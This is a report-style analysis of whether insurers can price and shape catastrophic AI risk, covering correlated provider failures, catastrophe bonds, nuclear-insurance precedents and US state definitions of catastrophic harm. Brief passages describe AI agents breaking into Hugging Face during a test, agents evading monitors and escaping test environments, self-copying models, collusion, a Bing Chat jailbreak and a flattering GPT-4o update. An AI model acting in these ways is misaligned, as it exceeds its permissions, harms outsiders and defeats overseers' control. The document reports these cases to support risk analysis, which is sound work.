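The blueprint lists six ways AI could cause losses at many companies at once. Dependence on cloud providers is the easiest to model. Amazon, Microsoft and Google supply roughly 60% of the cloud computing, storage and networking behind AI agents, and cyber insurers have modelled outages at such companies for years.

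Tools that many businesses share pose a similar problem on a smaller scale. Security researchers found a flaw in Agentforce, an agent product from the software company Salesforce, that could have exposed customer records at every business using it. Researchers have found most of the known flaws of this kind before anyone exploited them widely, so modellers have almost no losses to study.

The risk from the dominance of three model providers is harder to estimate because an AI model can malfunction while it is still online. In 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o more flattering and withdrew it a week later, after users found that it reinforced people's delusions. A provider may also retire a model that thousands of businesses rely on, which would change the risk at all of them on the same day.

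Trout and colleagues give two reasons why a failure might spread less than one would expect from the market shares. Each provider runs several families of models with different weaknesses, and most application developers keep a backup with another provider. The value of the backups depends on details that insurers do not have. If an outage costs 10,000 insured firms $100,000 each, the total is $1 billion. If 80% of the firms switch successfully to another provider, the total falls to $200 million. But if that 80% all try to switch in the same hour and overload the other providers, so that half of their backups fail, the total is $600 million. Backups would also have done little about the flattering update, since a business switches only when it notices a fault.

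Some vulnerabilities could affect every provider, such as poisoned training data, a trick that defeats the safeguards of all models, and hidden instructions that copy themselves from one agent to the next. Researchers have demonstrated such attacks, but none has yet caused a major loss. The blueprint adds that developers rebuild much of the technology every few months, so a hidden flaw has less time to do harm than a toxic substance whose victims file claims decades later.

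Changes in legal doctrine could raise claims on thousands of policies without any technical failure. In the 1980s, unexpected changes in liability law helped bring the American general liability insurance market close to collapse. Modellers can estimate what a given ruling would cost, but the records of past storms used in catastrophe models don't help predict how an appeals court will decide.

Interactions among agents from different companies are the least understood. Agents may fail to coordinate, pursue conflicting goals or collude, and each may react to what the others have just done, as trading programs have in sudden stock market crashes. In early 2023, users persuaded Microsoft's Bing Chat to act as an evil character and posted the results online. The chatbot then found those posts in later searches, which made the character easier to bring out. Trout and colleagues think at most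 50 people study such failures full time. They wrote that the incidents so far had been brief and had caused no catastrophic losses. The Hugging Face attack caused no catastrophic loss either, but the agents in it cooperated even though no one at OpenAI had planned it.

Xu and colleagues give a formula for what a shared failure does to an insurer that sells a very large number of policies:

variance of the average claim → q(1 − q)(S − I)²

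Let q be the yearly chance of the shared failure, S the average claim per policy in a year when it happens, and I the average in an ordinary year. If q is 1%, S is $1 million and I is $10,000, the insurer should expect to pay $19,900 per policy a year, with a standard deviation of about $98,500. Ordinary years provide plenty of data about I but very little about q and S, which account for about half of the expected cost and nearly all of the uncertainty.

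### What modellers have built so far

Trout and colleagues found no effort to model, track or limit correlated failures across populations of AI agents. Developers, academics and government institutes test models individually, which helps an underwriter assess one customer but not a portfolio of 10,000 customers. Insurers limit their exposure by excluding large failures at model suppliers and setting policy limits in the tens of millions of dollars.

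The blueprint calls for modelling firms and regulators to produce quantified scenarios, as Lloyd's and the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies have done for cyberattacks. Each scenario would define the event, estimate the losses that insurers should expect once in 100 and once in 250 years, and trace how those losses would reach reinsurers. The UK House of Commons Treasury Committee has made a similar request. Insurers would also need to know what share of agents depends on each model, cloud provider and data source, and which agents deal with one another, but nobody tracks this systematically.

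A survey could establish many of those shares within months. It could not establish how often the shared failures will happen.

### Disagreement over the odds

An event that would cost $100 billion has an expected annual cost of $100 million if its annual probability is 1 in 1,000, and $1 billion if it is 1 in 100. An insurer can always set a price, but it can sell the cover only if the buyer accepts that price.

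Suppose developers think the odds of a $100 billion loss in a given year are 1 in 1,000, and will pay up to three times their expected loss for insurance, or $300 million a year. An insurer that thinks the odds are 1 in 100 needs at least $1 billion a year to cover its expected loss. No price suits both, even though they agree about the size of the loss, the policy wording and who would be liable.

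Averaging the estimates does not help much, because the most pessimistic one dominates the average. For a $100 billion loss, an insurer that gives equal weight to annual odds of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 expects to pay $550 million a year. If it also gives a 10% weight to odds of 1 in 10, and splits the remaining 90% equally between the other two, the figure rises to about $1.5 billion, two-thirds of which comes from the 1 in 10 estimate.

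Competition can also lead insurers to charge too little. If three insurers estimate the odds at 1 in 1,000, 1 in 300 and 1 in 100, the most optimistic one can offer the lowest price and win the business. Economists call this the winner's curse. If the true odds are the average of the three estimates, the winner should charge about $480 million a year but may charge little more than $100 million. Trout noted in 2024 that insurers add a charge for uncertainty, probably to avoid this mistake. The charge protects the insurer but raises the price further above what an optimistic developer will pay.

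Waiting for evidence would not soon settle how likely a disaster is. An insurer that began by giving equal weight to annual odds of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 would still put a 48% chance on the higher odds after ten years without a disaster. By then, the AI models would also be very different from those at the start.

Informed people's estimates of extreme AI risk differ by much more than a factor of ten. Entrepreneur's *AI Leaders Are Privately Gaming Out What Happens* reports, citing Axios, that many insiders expect a catastrophic AI event within six to 12 months. Dario Amodei has warned that a swarm of agents could take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Greg Notch, the chief technology officer of the security firm Expel, called that idea "far-fetched". An insurer who saw a 50% chance of a $100 billion loss in the coming year would want $50 billion to cover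 it.

Disagreement about the odds matters less when the policy limit is low. If the insurer pays at most $50 million, its expected claim from the event is $50,000 a year at annual odds of 1 in 1,000 and $500,000 at 1 in 100. The insurer can base its price on the 1 in 100 estimate, and a large developer may well pay the difference without arguing. This probably helps to explain why insurers sell AI policies with $50 million limits although nobody knows the odds.

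The cost of capital would be an obstacle to insuring the full $100 billion even if everyone agreed on the odds of the loss. An insurer that held the whole sum for this one event and paid its investors 8% a year would need to charge $8 billion a year on top of expected claims. The price would depend more on the size of the loss than on its odds.

### From $100 billion of damage to trillions in lost output

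Trout and colleagues estimate that an AI disaster with about $100 billion of direct damage could cost the United States several trillion dollars of output over five years. They reason that insurers would withdraw cover, companies would stop adopting AI, regulators would react harshly, and investors would pull their money out. They refer to studies of large cyberattacks that measure how far total output over five years falls short of a forecast without the attack.

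Their main historical comparison, the attacks of 11 September, gives a figure much lower than $3 trillion. The attacks cost $150 billion in total, about 2.7 times the $56 billion for deaths and destroyed property. At that ratio, $100 billion of AI damage would lead to a total loss of roughly $270 billion, whereas a total of $3 trillion would require a ratio of 30.

It also requires a long slump. If the American economy produces $30 trillion a year and grows by 2%, as the blueprint assumes elsewhere, it will produce about $159 trillion over the next five years. Losing $3 trillion of that means producing 1.9% less than expected each year.

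The best argument for the higher estimate is that the economy depends heavily on AI investment, as it never did on potential terrorist targets. The blueprint puts technology companies' spending on AI infrastructure at about $400 billion a year, and planned spending has since grown. If it all stopped for five years, $2 trillion of spending would disappear, not counting the effect on share prices and lending. But companies would spend some of the money on other things, and part of it buys imported chips, which add nothing to American output. Trout and colleagues also say that disappointing profits could end the boom even without a disaster, so a disaster might deserve only part of the blame.

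The estimated loss of trillions is therefore possible, but only if several reactions happen together. Governments could interrupt at least one of them, as they did in 2001 when they replaced the cover that insurers had withdrawn. Most of the lost output would also not lead to insurance claims, because insurers pay for damaged property, interrupted business and legal liability, but not for a factory that a nervous company decides not to build. The estimate gives governments a reason to prepare, but to set a premium, an insurer needs to know how much of the first $100 billion its policies cover.

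### Scenarios that insurers must cost

American insurers already estimate the cost of disasters that have never happened. Each year the Treasury describes a hypothetical terrorist attack and asks them how much they would have to pay. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) proposes a similar exercise for AI.

The exercise, called a data call, is part of the terrorism insurance programme that Congress created after 2001. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), most statistics on terrorism insurance came from private surveys until a 2015 law required the Treasury to collect its own. Insurance Journal (2016) reported that the first data call was voluntary. Since 2017, insurers have had to take part unless they earn less than $10 million in the relevant premiums.

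In the 2026 scenario, terrorists hijack a cargo plane full of fuel and blow it up over several data centres in Virginia, and at about the same time they attack a large cloud provider with malware. The Treasury gives insurers the coordinates of the crash and the kinds of buildings it hits, and tells them to assume that the cloud service returns within a week. Each insurer adds up its losses from property damage, interrupted business and disability claims, and calculates how much it would pay and how much the government would pay. An outside company combines the answers and removes the insurers' names before passing them to the Treasury.

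Carpenter and his co-authors estimate that more than 700 insurers took part in 2017, compared with 57 firms in a Lloyd's exercise in 2023. At least 90% of relevant insurers respond, and the programme costs $4 million to $7 million a year. A modelled attack on nuclear power plants produced total losses of more than $240 billion.

The exercise estimates the cost of an attack but not the price of insuring against it. Carpenter and colleagues do not mention asking insurers how likely the attack is. In terms of the hurricane model, insurers supply the exposure, the vulnerability and the financial terms for one storm, but nobody supplies its probability. The exercise could help confirm that an AI disaster would cost $100 billion, but insurers would still disagree about whether to charge $100 million or $1 billion a year to cover it.

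Estimating the cost of an AI model's failure is still useful, because an insurer would have to find out which of its customers use the model and which of its policies would pay, and most insurers know neither. In *Dark Speculation* (2025), Carpenter and three co-authors argued that such exercises would be valuable even if the damage estimates were rough, because people who work through a disaster think of ways to prevent it.

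Carpenter and colleagues go further and say that underwriting would calm exaggerated fears by giving less weight to the least plausible disasters. This is doubtful in an exercise where insurers must take the scenario as given, because an underwriter can correct an inflated estimate of the damage but cannot say that the attack will never happen.

They accept that AI disasters might be global and set off further disasters, so the exercise would have to grow well beyond its present form. But they argue that many of the losses would resemble ones insurers already estimate, that nobody can know what is feasible without trying, and that a trial would be cheap. This argument is convincing for a cyberattack on the banks but less so for a loss of control over AI, because insurers have no records of anything closely equivalent.

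Trout and colleagues suggest that, as a smaller first step, the Treasury choose an AI-enabled attack for its next terrorism scenario. That would need no new programme, but it would leave out accidental AI failures, and Congress would have to renew the existing programme beyond 2027.

Researchers have written some of the stories that such a scenario would need. Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026) describes a study of how an AI-enabled terrorist attack might happen. The researchers count an attack as major if it causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, thresholds that some AI laws use. Stephen Casper, one of the researchers and a co-author of the blueprint, expects the attackers to use either a poorly safeguarded commercial model or one that anybody can download. An insurer could use this to choose which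 events to model first.

### How accurate nuclear insurers were

Trout and colleagues claim that nuclear insurers rated accidents with "remarkable accuracy" by the 1970s despite having very little data. If so, AI insurers might be able to estimate the odds of a disaster before one happens.

Nuclear insurers relied on causal modelling, which breaks a rare accident into a chain of more common failures. Say that a reactor's main pump fails once in ten years, the backup pump fails to start one time in 20, and the operators miss the problem half the time. The chance of an accident is then:

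1/10 × 1/20 × 1/2 = 1 in 400 per year

Engineers can estimate each number from inspections and routine faults without seeing an accident. The method badly underestimates the risk if the failures share a cause. If a flood that stops the main pump always stops the backup too, the answer becomes 1 in 20.

Insurers put the chance of a serious incident at 1 in 400 per reactor-year, while the government put it at 1 in 20,000. Three Mile Island happened in 1979, after American nuclear power plants had run for only a few hundred reactor-years, which fits the insurers' figure far better. The plants have since run for more than 4,000 reactor-years. The insurers' figure implies at least ten serious incidents in that time, but no American nuclear power plant has had another accident as severe as Three Mile Island.

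The insurers' estimate could still be right if they counted much smaller incidents as serious, or if the plants became safer after 1979, partly because of the inspections that insurers and the industry introduced. The current premium gives some support to the first explanation. At about $1.1 million a year for $500 million of cover, it would pay for one full loss every 455 years and leave nothing for expenses, so the insurers presumably think a loss of that size is much rarer than 1 in 400.

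The later study found only that the insurers' estimate was of the right order of magnitude. Such an estimate can still be several times too high or too low, which for a $100 billion event could mean the difference between charging $300 million and $1 billion. Nuclear insurers could tolerate such errors because the policy limit capped what they would pay. Their record is good evidence that engineers can improve greatly on an official guess, but weaker evidence that insurers can price a whole catastrophe.

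The method would suit some AI accidents. An insurer could estimate how often an agent tries to leave its test environment, how often the barrier fails, and how often the monitors miss the attempt. But unlike a mechanical part such as a pump, an agent can look for ways past the safeguards. An agent capable of getting through the barrier is more likely than others to evade the monitors, so multiplying the separate probabilities would make the accident look rarer than it is.

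### Prices from catastrophe bonds

A market might produce a price for extreme AI losses where experts cannot agree on one. Under AI Frontiers' proposal for AI catastrophe bonds, a special company would hold investors' money in safe assets and pay it out if a specified disaster occurred. In return, developers would pay the investors a yearly return, called a coupon.

The proposal assumes that investors would expect to lose 2% of their money a year and would want a large reward for the uncertainty:

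coupon = 2% + (4 to 6) × 2% = 10% to 14% a year

If five developers each paid $10 million a year in catastrophe bond coupons, the payments would support roughly $350 million to $500 million of cover, or at most 0.5% of a $100 billion loss. The proposal projects that the market will reach $3 billion to $5 billion within years if it catches on. Trout and colleagues are less hopeful because catastrophe bonds provide only about 0.5% of cover in the cyber market.

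Even a small bond would have a public price, but the price would be hard to interpret. A 12% coupon might mean that investors expect to lose 2% a year and want six times that, or that they expect to lose 4% and want three times that. The 2% in the proposal is an assumption, not a figure derived from market prices.

Investors would also want a higher coupon on AI catastrophe bonds because an AI disaster would probably cause technology shares to crash, so they would lose money on their bonds and their shares at once. Investors like hurricane bonds because a hurricane has little effect on the stock market. Holders of AI bonds could protect themselves by betting against technology shares, but the coupon would have to cover the cost.

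The risk reflected in a bond's price depends on what triggers the payout. A bond might pay out when a court awards damages, which could take years, or when losses from AI across the industry pass a set sum. It could also pay out when a measurable event occurs, such as an AI system gaining unauthorised access to a certain amount of computing power. Investors in that last kind of bond would estimate the chance of unauthorised access, even if it did no harm.

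AI Frontiers suggests that a failure to sell the bonds could be a sign that the risk is higher than developers think. But it could equally mean that investors did not understand the trigger or did not trust what the developers had told them.

An insurer might learn more from comparing bonds than from any single price. If two developers sold bonds with the same trigger at the same time, and one paid 14% and the other 10%, the gap would reflect what investors thought of their safeguards. The proposal would weaken this signal by using a safety index to set part of each developer's coupon, so the gap would partly reflect the judgement of whoever compiled the index. Bond prices, like insurance premiums, would also leave out the risk of human extinction.

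## Whether refusing or requiring cover changes what developers do

A developer that cannot buy insurance can usually carry on without it. A refusal changes what the developer does only if it needs the policy for something else, such as getting a bank loan, winning a customer or complying with the law.

### What frontier developers can buy

Anthropic made its prospectus public on 26 October 2026, before selling shares on the stock market. The company warned investors that any single insurer, and possibly the whole industry, might lack the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to National Law Review. It also warned that it might be unable to get cover for some AI liabilities "on commercially reasonable terms, or at all". International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* quotes the summary of risks: "our contractual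 protections and insurance may be insufficient".

Companies have a reason to list every possible risk in a prospectus, because a shareholder who was warned has a weaker case in court. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* cites Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings, who notes that companies commonly disclose many risks. Anthropic's warning is therefore good evidence that it expects to be underinsured, but weaker evidence of how much cover insurers could provide.

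The policies on sale suggest that the warning is accurate. Munich Re's $50 million limit for errors by AI models is tiny for a company of Anthropic's size. Anthropic takes in that much in less than ten hours, based on the revenue of $11.6 billion for the quarter to June reported in The Tribune's *Anthropics IPO filing reveals 1,300% revenue growth, USD 132.9 billion accumulated deficit* (2026). Developers also hold ordinary liability and cyber policies, but industry insiders told the Wall Street Journal, in the article carried by Hindustan Times, that AI claims could exceed those limits too. Nick Studer of Marsh said there was too little capacity for every aspect of the risk, but that this was changing.

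Developers buy small policies partly to reassure regulators and investors, since a policy shows that an outsider has examined the risk and accepted some of it. Before setting a price, insurers often run what amounts to an audit, simulating how frequently the model will make errors. But an insurer will not spend more on an audit than the policy can earn. If it charged 10% of the limit, a $50 million policy would bring in $5 million a year, and the insurer would need most of that for claims. The rest might pay for testing how often a model invents facts, but probably not for thoroughly investigating whether it could help someone design a pathogen.

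### Paying from their own funds

In October 2025 OpenAI was considering self-insurance, which means paying losses from its own money, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*, which relays a Financial Times report. It would use some of the roughly $60 billion it had raised from investors. It had only about $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks. Insurers feared "nuclear verdicts", the industry's term for enormous damages awards.

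Self-insurance can be good for safety when the developer can pay for the losses it causes. Suppose a developer with $130 billion has a 1% chance each year of causing a $20 billion loss, and a safeguard costing $60 million a year would halve that chance. The safeguard would save the developer $100 million a year in expected losses, so the developer would buy it. If an insurer took over the whole loss for a flat premium, the developer would save nothing by being careful. An insurer that cut the premium for the safeguard would only restore the incentive the developer had without insurance.

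Even a rich developer may have less money to spare than its bank balance suggests. Anthropic held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, but it had also committed to $900.9 billion of purchases and leases, mostly for computing, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. About half of that falls due by the end of 2030, or more than $100 billion a year, while the company's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33 billion. Victims of a catastrophe could have to compete with the company's suppliers for the same money.

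Anthropic could in principle sell more shares to pay a large judgment, since the stock market valued it at about $1.5 trillion when it listed. But the catastrophe that led to the judgment would probably destroy much of that value. Trout warns that a large disaster, or simply a collapse in investors' confidence, could leave AI companies unable to pay what they owe.

### Lenders, investors and customers

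After insurers lost $32.5 billion in the attacks of 11 September 2001, their refusal to cover terrorism stalled construction projects because bank loans often require that cover, as Trout explains. Lenders want to be repaid if a building they financed is destroyed.

Banks have less power over a company that can raise money by selling shares. Anthropic's share offering and a simultaneous private sale raised about $119.5 billion, according to NTV's *Anthropic'ten ilk halka arzda 1 milyar 127 milyon hisse satışı* (2026), although some of this went to existing shareholders. Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and other technology companies bought $26 billion of shares in the private sale. Several of them have large contracts to supply Anthropic, so they would lose business if it slowed down until it could find insurance.

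Public investors knew about the gap in cover and bought anyway. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 17 November, estimated a price of $70 to $78 a share. The company sold the shares at $83, and they rose another 17% on the first day of trading, as Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO Listing LIVE Updates* (2026) reports. Investors had reportedly ordered six times as many shares as were available, according to Hunton. They may still have offered somewhat less because of the risk, since nobody can tell what they would have paid if Anthropic had been fully insured.

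Customers could insist that a developer carry insurance, and Hunton advises businesses to consider such terms in their contracts with AI suppliers. Around 250 customers each brought Anthropic at least $10 million over the previous 12 months, and some of them might be able to demand insurance. So far customers don't seem to be limiting their purchases, since existing ones were spending roughly nine times as much as a year earlier.

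Customers would also ask mainly for protection against their own losses. A bank wants to know who will pay if a model corrupts its records, but it has little reason to bargain on behalf of strangers who might die in a pandemic.

A small company that sells an AI agent to hospitals is in a weaker position, because a cautious hospital may buy from somebody else if no insurer will cover the agent. Insurers' refusals are therefore more likely to change the behaviour of businesses that build products on frontier models than of the companies that train those models. For the companies that train them, a legal duty to insure would be the strongest pressure.

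### When insurance makes a company more careful

Insurance creates moral hazard, but an insurer can also make a company more careful through inspections, premiums and policy conditions. In December 2025, Trout set out when the insurer's influence is likely to outweigh the moral hazard. He argues that this can happen only where something has already weakened the company's incentive to take care. A company that could pay for all the harm it caused, and judged the risks correctly, would be no safer with an insurer.

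The table shows problems that he considers, with examples of what an insurer might do about them.

| Problem | Effect on a developer | What an insurer could do |
|---|---|---|
| It cannot pay full damages | It ignores losses beyond its assets | Charge for those losses, up to the policy limit |
| It is racing for market share | It shortens tests to release a model sooner | Refuse to cover a rushed release |
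| Rivals benefit from its safety research | It waits for others to do the research | Pay for research that protects all its customers |
| One accident would damage the whole industry's reputation | It relies on others to be careful | Hold every developer to the same standard |
| It expects the government to rescue it | It discounts part of the loss | Charge for the full loss |
| Its founders are overconfident | It dismisses rare disasters | Use an independent estimate of the risk |

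Whether an insurer would fund research depends largely on how many developers it covers. Suppose a research project costs $100 million and would save each of five developers $30 million in expected losses. No developer would pay for it alone. An insurer that covered all five would save $150 million in expected claims and could profitably fund it. If five competing insurers each covered one developer, none would fund it alone, because each would save only $30 million. This is one reason Trout favours a single specialised insurer.

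The prospect of a public rescue, which Trout calls charity hazard, can discourage even a developer with plenty of money from buying safeguards. In the earlier example of a $20 billion loss and a $60 million safeguard, if the developer thinks the government would pay in half of all cases, the safeguard saves it only $50 million a year, so it no longer buys it. Calls for a federal liability backstop suggest that some people in the industry have considered such help. An insurer could correct the problem by charging for the whole loss, but only if it did not expect a rescue too.

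Trout expects insurers to do the most good where accidents are catastrophic, which he puts at more than $100 million of harm, and where the victims are not customers. A developer whose product keeps injuring its buyers loses sales even if nobody sues, but injured strangers were not buying from it anyway. His frontier AI example is a model that copies itself to other servers during testing and commits several major cybercrimes. Seven months after Trout gave this example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. They did far less damage than the model in his example, but their victim was also an outsider.

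Some evidence suggests that compulsory cover can change the behaviour of companies that would otherwise escape liability. Trout cites two studies of environmental damage as strong evidence that companies take less care when they cannot pay for the harm. One, by Judson Boomhower in 2019, also found that an insurance requirement for drilling companies improved outcomes. But insurers can learn a lot about drilling from past wells, and a polluted site is a much smaller loss than the AI catastrophes Trout has in mind.

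However, he also notes that a company near bankruptcy may spend freely on precautions, since the money would otherwise go to the people suing it. This effect applies to precautions that make an accident less likely, but not to those that make it less severe. It also weakens as accidents become rarer, so it would do little to prevent a once-in-a-century disaster.

Whether an insurer uses its opportunity to reduce risk depends on the customer, the risk, the type of insurer and the market. Some of these factors are unfavorable for frontier AI, because the technology changes quickly and developers know far more about it than insurers do. Trout concludes that insurers could reduce the risk substantially but probably won't by default, so he proposes a narrow legal duty to insure against catastrophes.

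Trout argues that even a crude premium would help, despite the problem of measuring safeguards. If an insurer charged according to a developer's size and how widely customers used its models, the developer would pay more as it expanded, and might therefore expand more slowly. The size of this effect depends on the amount of cover. At a premium of 10% of the limit, a $50 million policy would cost Anthropic $5 million a year, or about 0.01% of its revenue at the rate of the June quarter. A $50 billion policy would cost $5 billion a year, which is more than its operating profit at the same rate. The larger premium could well slow the company's expansion, but no insurer sells a $50 billion policy.

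### The safety record in other industries

Insurers helped make several dangerous industries safer, though it is hard to say by how much. The table's figures for safety improvements at work, on the roads and in nuclear power come from Trout, and its account of anaesthesia comes from Trout and colleagues.

| Industry | What insurers did | What improved | Other likely causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electrical goods | Founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to test products | Insurers and later electrical codes relied on its tests | Better wiring and product design |
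| Factories | Sent inspectors and safety engineers after employers became liable in the 1910s | Injury rates fell 50% from 1926 to 1945 | Liability itself, newer machines, different kinds of work |
| Cars | Paid for crash ratings and lobbied for airbag laws | Deaths per mile fell 90% over the 20th century | Better roads, seat belts and medical care |
| Anaesthesia | Provided malpractice claims for researchers to study | Deaths fell sharply | New equipment and doctors' own standards |
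| Nuclear power | Inspected plants and rated their safety | Critical safety incidents fell more than tenfold while output per plant rose | Federal regulation and the owners' fear of closure |

These improvements happened while insurers were active, but none was measured against a comparison group, so the figures don't show what would have happened without insurers.

The car figure is the weakest evidence that insurers improved safety. Trout dates their crash ratings to after the Second World War, but the 90% fall covers the whole century, so the ratings can't explain the earlier part of it. They may still have improved safety a great deal afterwards, because a few large insurers could organise and pay for crash tests far more easily than millions of drivers could.

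Insurers have a stronger claim to some of the credit for safer factories. Their inspectors worked directly on the machines and practices that injured people, and injuries fell over the following decades. But the same laws that brought in the inspectors also made employers pay for injuries, which gave employers their own reason to install guards. A researcher could isolate the insurers' contribution by comparing insured employers with similar employers that paid their own claims under the same law.

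Insurers' most useful contribution to anaesthesia was information. The Closed Claims Project collected closed malpractice cases so that anaesthetists could look for patterns that no single hospital would notice. The American doctors' professional society ran the project, and monitors that warn of low oxygen spread through operating theatres at about the same time. Trout and colleagues say only that the resulting best practices "helped" reduce deaths, which seems right. AI insurers could pool claims in the same way to study frequent errors, but this would be much less useful for a disaster that has never produced a claim.

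Underwriters Laboratories is the clearest case of insurers creating a safety institution, since they founded it for their own purposes, but the number of fires it prevented is much harder to establish.

Nuclear power is the closest comparison to frontier AI because it has few owners and a risk of rare but very large accidents. Peer inspections through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations probably put more pressure on a plant's managers than the mutual insurer's premiums did. The owners also worked under a federal regulator that licensed every reactor and could shut it down. A mutual insurer for AI developers without such a regulator would lack part of the system that produced nuclear power's safety record.

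### Cyber insurance and the sceptics

Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff draw the opposite lesson from cyber insurance, arguing that liability insurers are unlikely to price AI coverage in a way that makes developers safer. *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance*, which Schwarcz published with Kenneth Abraham in 2022, is a broader criticism. Trout cites it for cases in which insurers failed to control moral hazard, didn't cooperate, or charged too little to win business. Sometimes they encouraged customers to complete safety checklists that served mainly as a defence in court.

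An insurer can sometimes save more by spending on lawyers than on safety. Suppose a company has a 1% chance of an accident, victims would have a 50% chance of winning damages, and the insurer would pay $100 million if they won. The insurer's expected payout is $500,000. Better monitoring could halve the chance of an accident for $150,000, while better lawyers could halve the victims' chance of winning for $50,000. Either would cut the expected payout to $250,000, so the insurer would hire the lawyers first, although they would do nothing to prevent an accident.

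Something similar has happened after cyberattacks. Trout describes insurers providing lawyers who stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the attacked company, because a written report might become evidence of negligence. This made the company less likely to lose a lawsuit but also less likely to learn what had gone wrong. An AI developer in the same position might never find out why its agent escaped.

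Trout accepts that this is a real problem and thinks only legislation can solve it. Laws that require companies to report breaches have made it harder for cyber insurers to hide incidents, and he considers California's transparency law for frontier developers a step in the same direction. The strict liability he proposes for catastrophes would also make a report of careless work less damaging to the developer in court, though its lawyers could still dispute whether its model caused the harm.

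Trout also points to recent progress in cyber insurance. Insurers used to rely on long annual questionnaires, but now scan their customers' systems continuously for weaknesses. They have also broadly agreed to require certain controls, including multi-factor authentication. This is encouraging because AI insurers could adopt similar methods from the start, but it is less persuasive as evidence that the internet is safer. Trout notes that cyber insurance is profitable, but an insurer can stay profitable while attacks increase if it raises prices and lowers coverage limits fast enough.

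Cyber insurers can scan a customer's network from outside or through its cloud provider. But a frontier developer's most dangerous work may happen on an internal system with an unreleased model, so an AI insurer without a right to inspect would have to rely on questionnaires, as cyber insurers once did.

Trout and the sceptics agree that the market will not make frontier developers safe by itself. The sceptics' evidence comes mostly from insurers that compete for many customers. It gives good reason to doubt that $50 million policies will do much for safety, but it is less relevant to one insurer that covers every major developer and stands to lose billions. However, Trout's best precedent for such an insurer comes from a single industry, in which the state already controlled who could operate.

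### A duty to insure that no insurer will meet

If a law required developers to buy cover that nobody sells, its effect would depend on what it accepted in place of that cover. The table uses $50 billion, the blueprint's rough boundary for private cover.

| What the law requires | Who could comply now | Likely effect on safety |
|---|---|---|
| A policy with a $50 million limit | Most developers that an insurer will accept | Small; the premium and the audit are both modest |
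| A $50 billion policy from an independent insurer | Nobody | Training stops, moves elsewhere or continues illegally |
| A $50 billion policy or the same amount in its own assets | A few of the richest developers | They have more to lose, but nobody outside inspects them |
| A $50 billion policy from a pool that must offer one | Any developer that can pay the premium and meet the conditions | Depends on how well the pool inspects and sets prices |

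A rule requiring only a token amount of insurance is the easiest to pass, because it would disrupt nobody. It could do harm if customers or officials took an insurance certificate as proof that a developer could pay for a catastrophe. The rule might still help with everyday accidents, especially among small companies that would otherwise have no insurance.

The second rule would in effect be a ban that applied to careful and careless developers alike. A developer that improved its safeguards would still be banned unless an insurer then offered it cover. A legislature that wanted a ban could write one directly and state what a developer must do to have it lifted.

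Letting developers use their own assets would avoid a general ban, but it would favour the largest companies. Anthropic could perhaps set aside $50 billion if it delayed some purchases, while a new competitor could not. According to studies that Trout cites, an asset requirement may work better than insurance where a company mainly controls how likely an accident is, and insurance may work better where the company mainly controls how bad the accident will be. A frontier developer controls both to some extent, because it can isolate a model to make an escape less likely, and can limit the damage by watching for escapes and shutting the model down.

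Lawmakers would also have to decide whether to accept captives, which insure only their parent companies. Trout reports that companies such as Google and Microsoft already use them. If lawmakers accepted captives, they should at least require them to hold real assets that the parent could not spend.

If insurers refuse cover, Trout proposes a joint-underwriting company, which would more or less force them to offer it together. He thinks it would charge higher premiums than a developers' mutual and have a more hostile relationship with its customers, so he would use it only if developers failed to form a mutual. If 100 insurers shared a $50 billion policy equally, each would risk $500 million. Some might leave the market to avoid that risk, and those that stayed would have to keep enough capital for the worst year.

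The nuclear industry has a body of this kind, American Nuclear Insurers, which shows that insurers can share a risk that none of them wants to bear alone. But the private layer of nuclear liability cover is $500 million per site, a hundredth of the $50 billion in the table. For cover close to that amount, the government would probably have to take on part of the risk or act as the insurer. It would then need inspectors who understood frontier models, and would face pressure from developers to keep premiums low.

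Governments have tended to provide cover when its absence threatened an industry they wanted. The United States did so for nuclear reactors in 1957 and for terrorism risk in 2002. A developer could reasonably expect similar help, and keep training in the belief that a requirement to buy insurance nobody sells would soon be relaxed. Legislators could weaken that belief by deciding in advance what happens if no private policy is available by a fixed date. For example, the developer might have to join the pool, pay its premium and admit its inspectors, or else stop training models above a stated capability threshold. Even then, it might be able to train the model in a country without such a rule.

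## Whether one definition can work in several legal systems

A frontier developer can train a model in Texas, sell it in Germany and owe damages in Britain, with insurers in London and Bermuda paying part of those damages. If those places define dangerous AI activity differently, a policy's exclusion might apply to an accident in one country and not in another.

A definition can spread from one legislature to others. California enacted a definition of catastrophic AI risk in September 2025. New York then replaced the AI safety law it had passed that year with a text that follows California's almost word for word. Illinois adopted nearly the same wording in July 2026. No treaty or federal law required New York or Illinois to follow California. But the three states share a currency, a language and much of their criminal law, so copying was far easier for them than it would be for France or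 China.

### Existing definitions of catastrophic harm

AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws from researchers at Georgetown University, reproduces the California act. Under it, a risk is catastrophic if it meets four conditions:

1. The risk is foreseeable and material.
2. A frontier model would materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage to property or loss of it.
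3. All of that harm would come from a single incident.
4. In that incident, the model would give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, act without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or a serious crime, or evade the control of its developer or user.

The act leaves out risks from lawful activity of the federal government and from information that people could find elsewhere. It also does not count a fall in share prices as damage.

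The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* applies the same four conditions to models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York. In *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine calls the Illinois definition "virtually identical" to the other two.

European law does not use such figures. *Article 51* of the EU AI Act covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of significant effects on health, safety, fundamental rights or society that can spread at scale. The European Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk even if its training used fewer operations than the act's threshold of 10²⁵, and the Commission says a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive.

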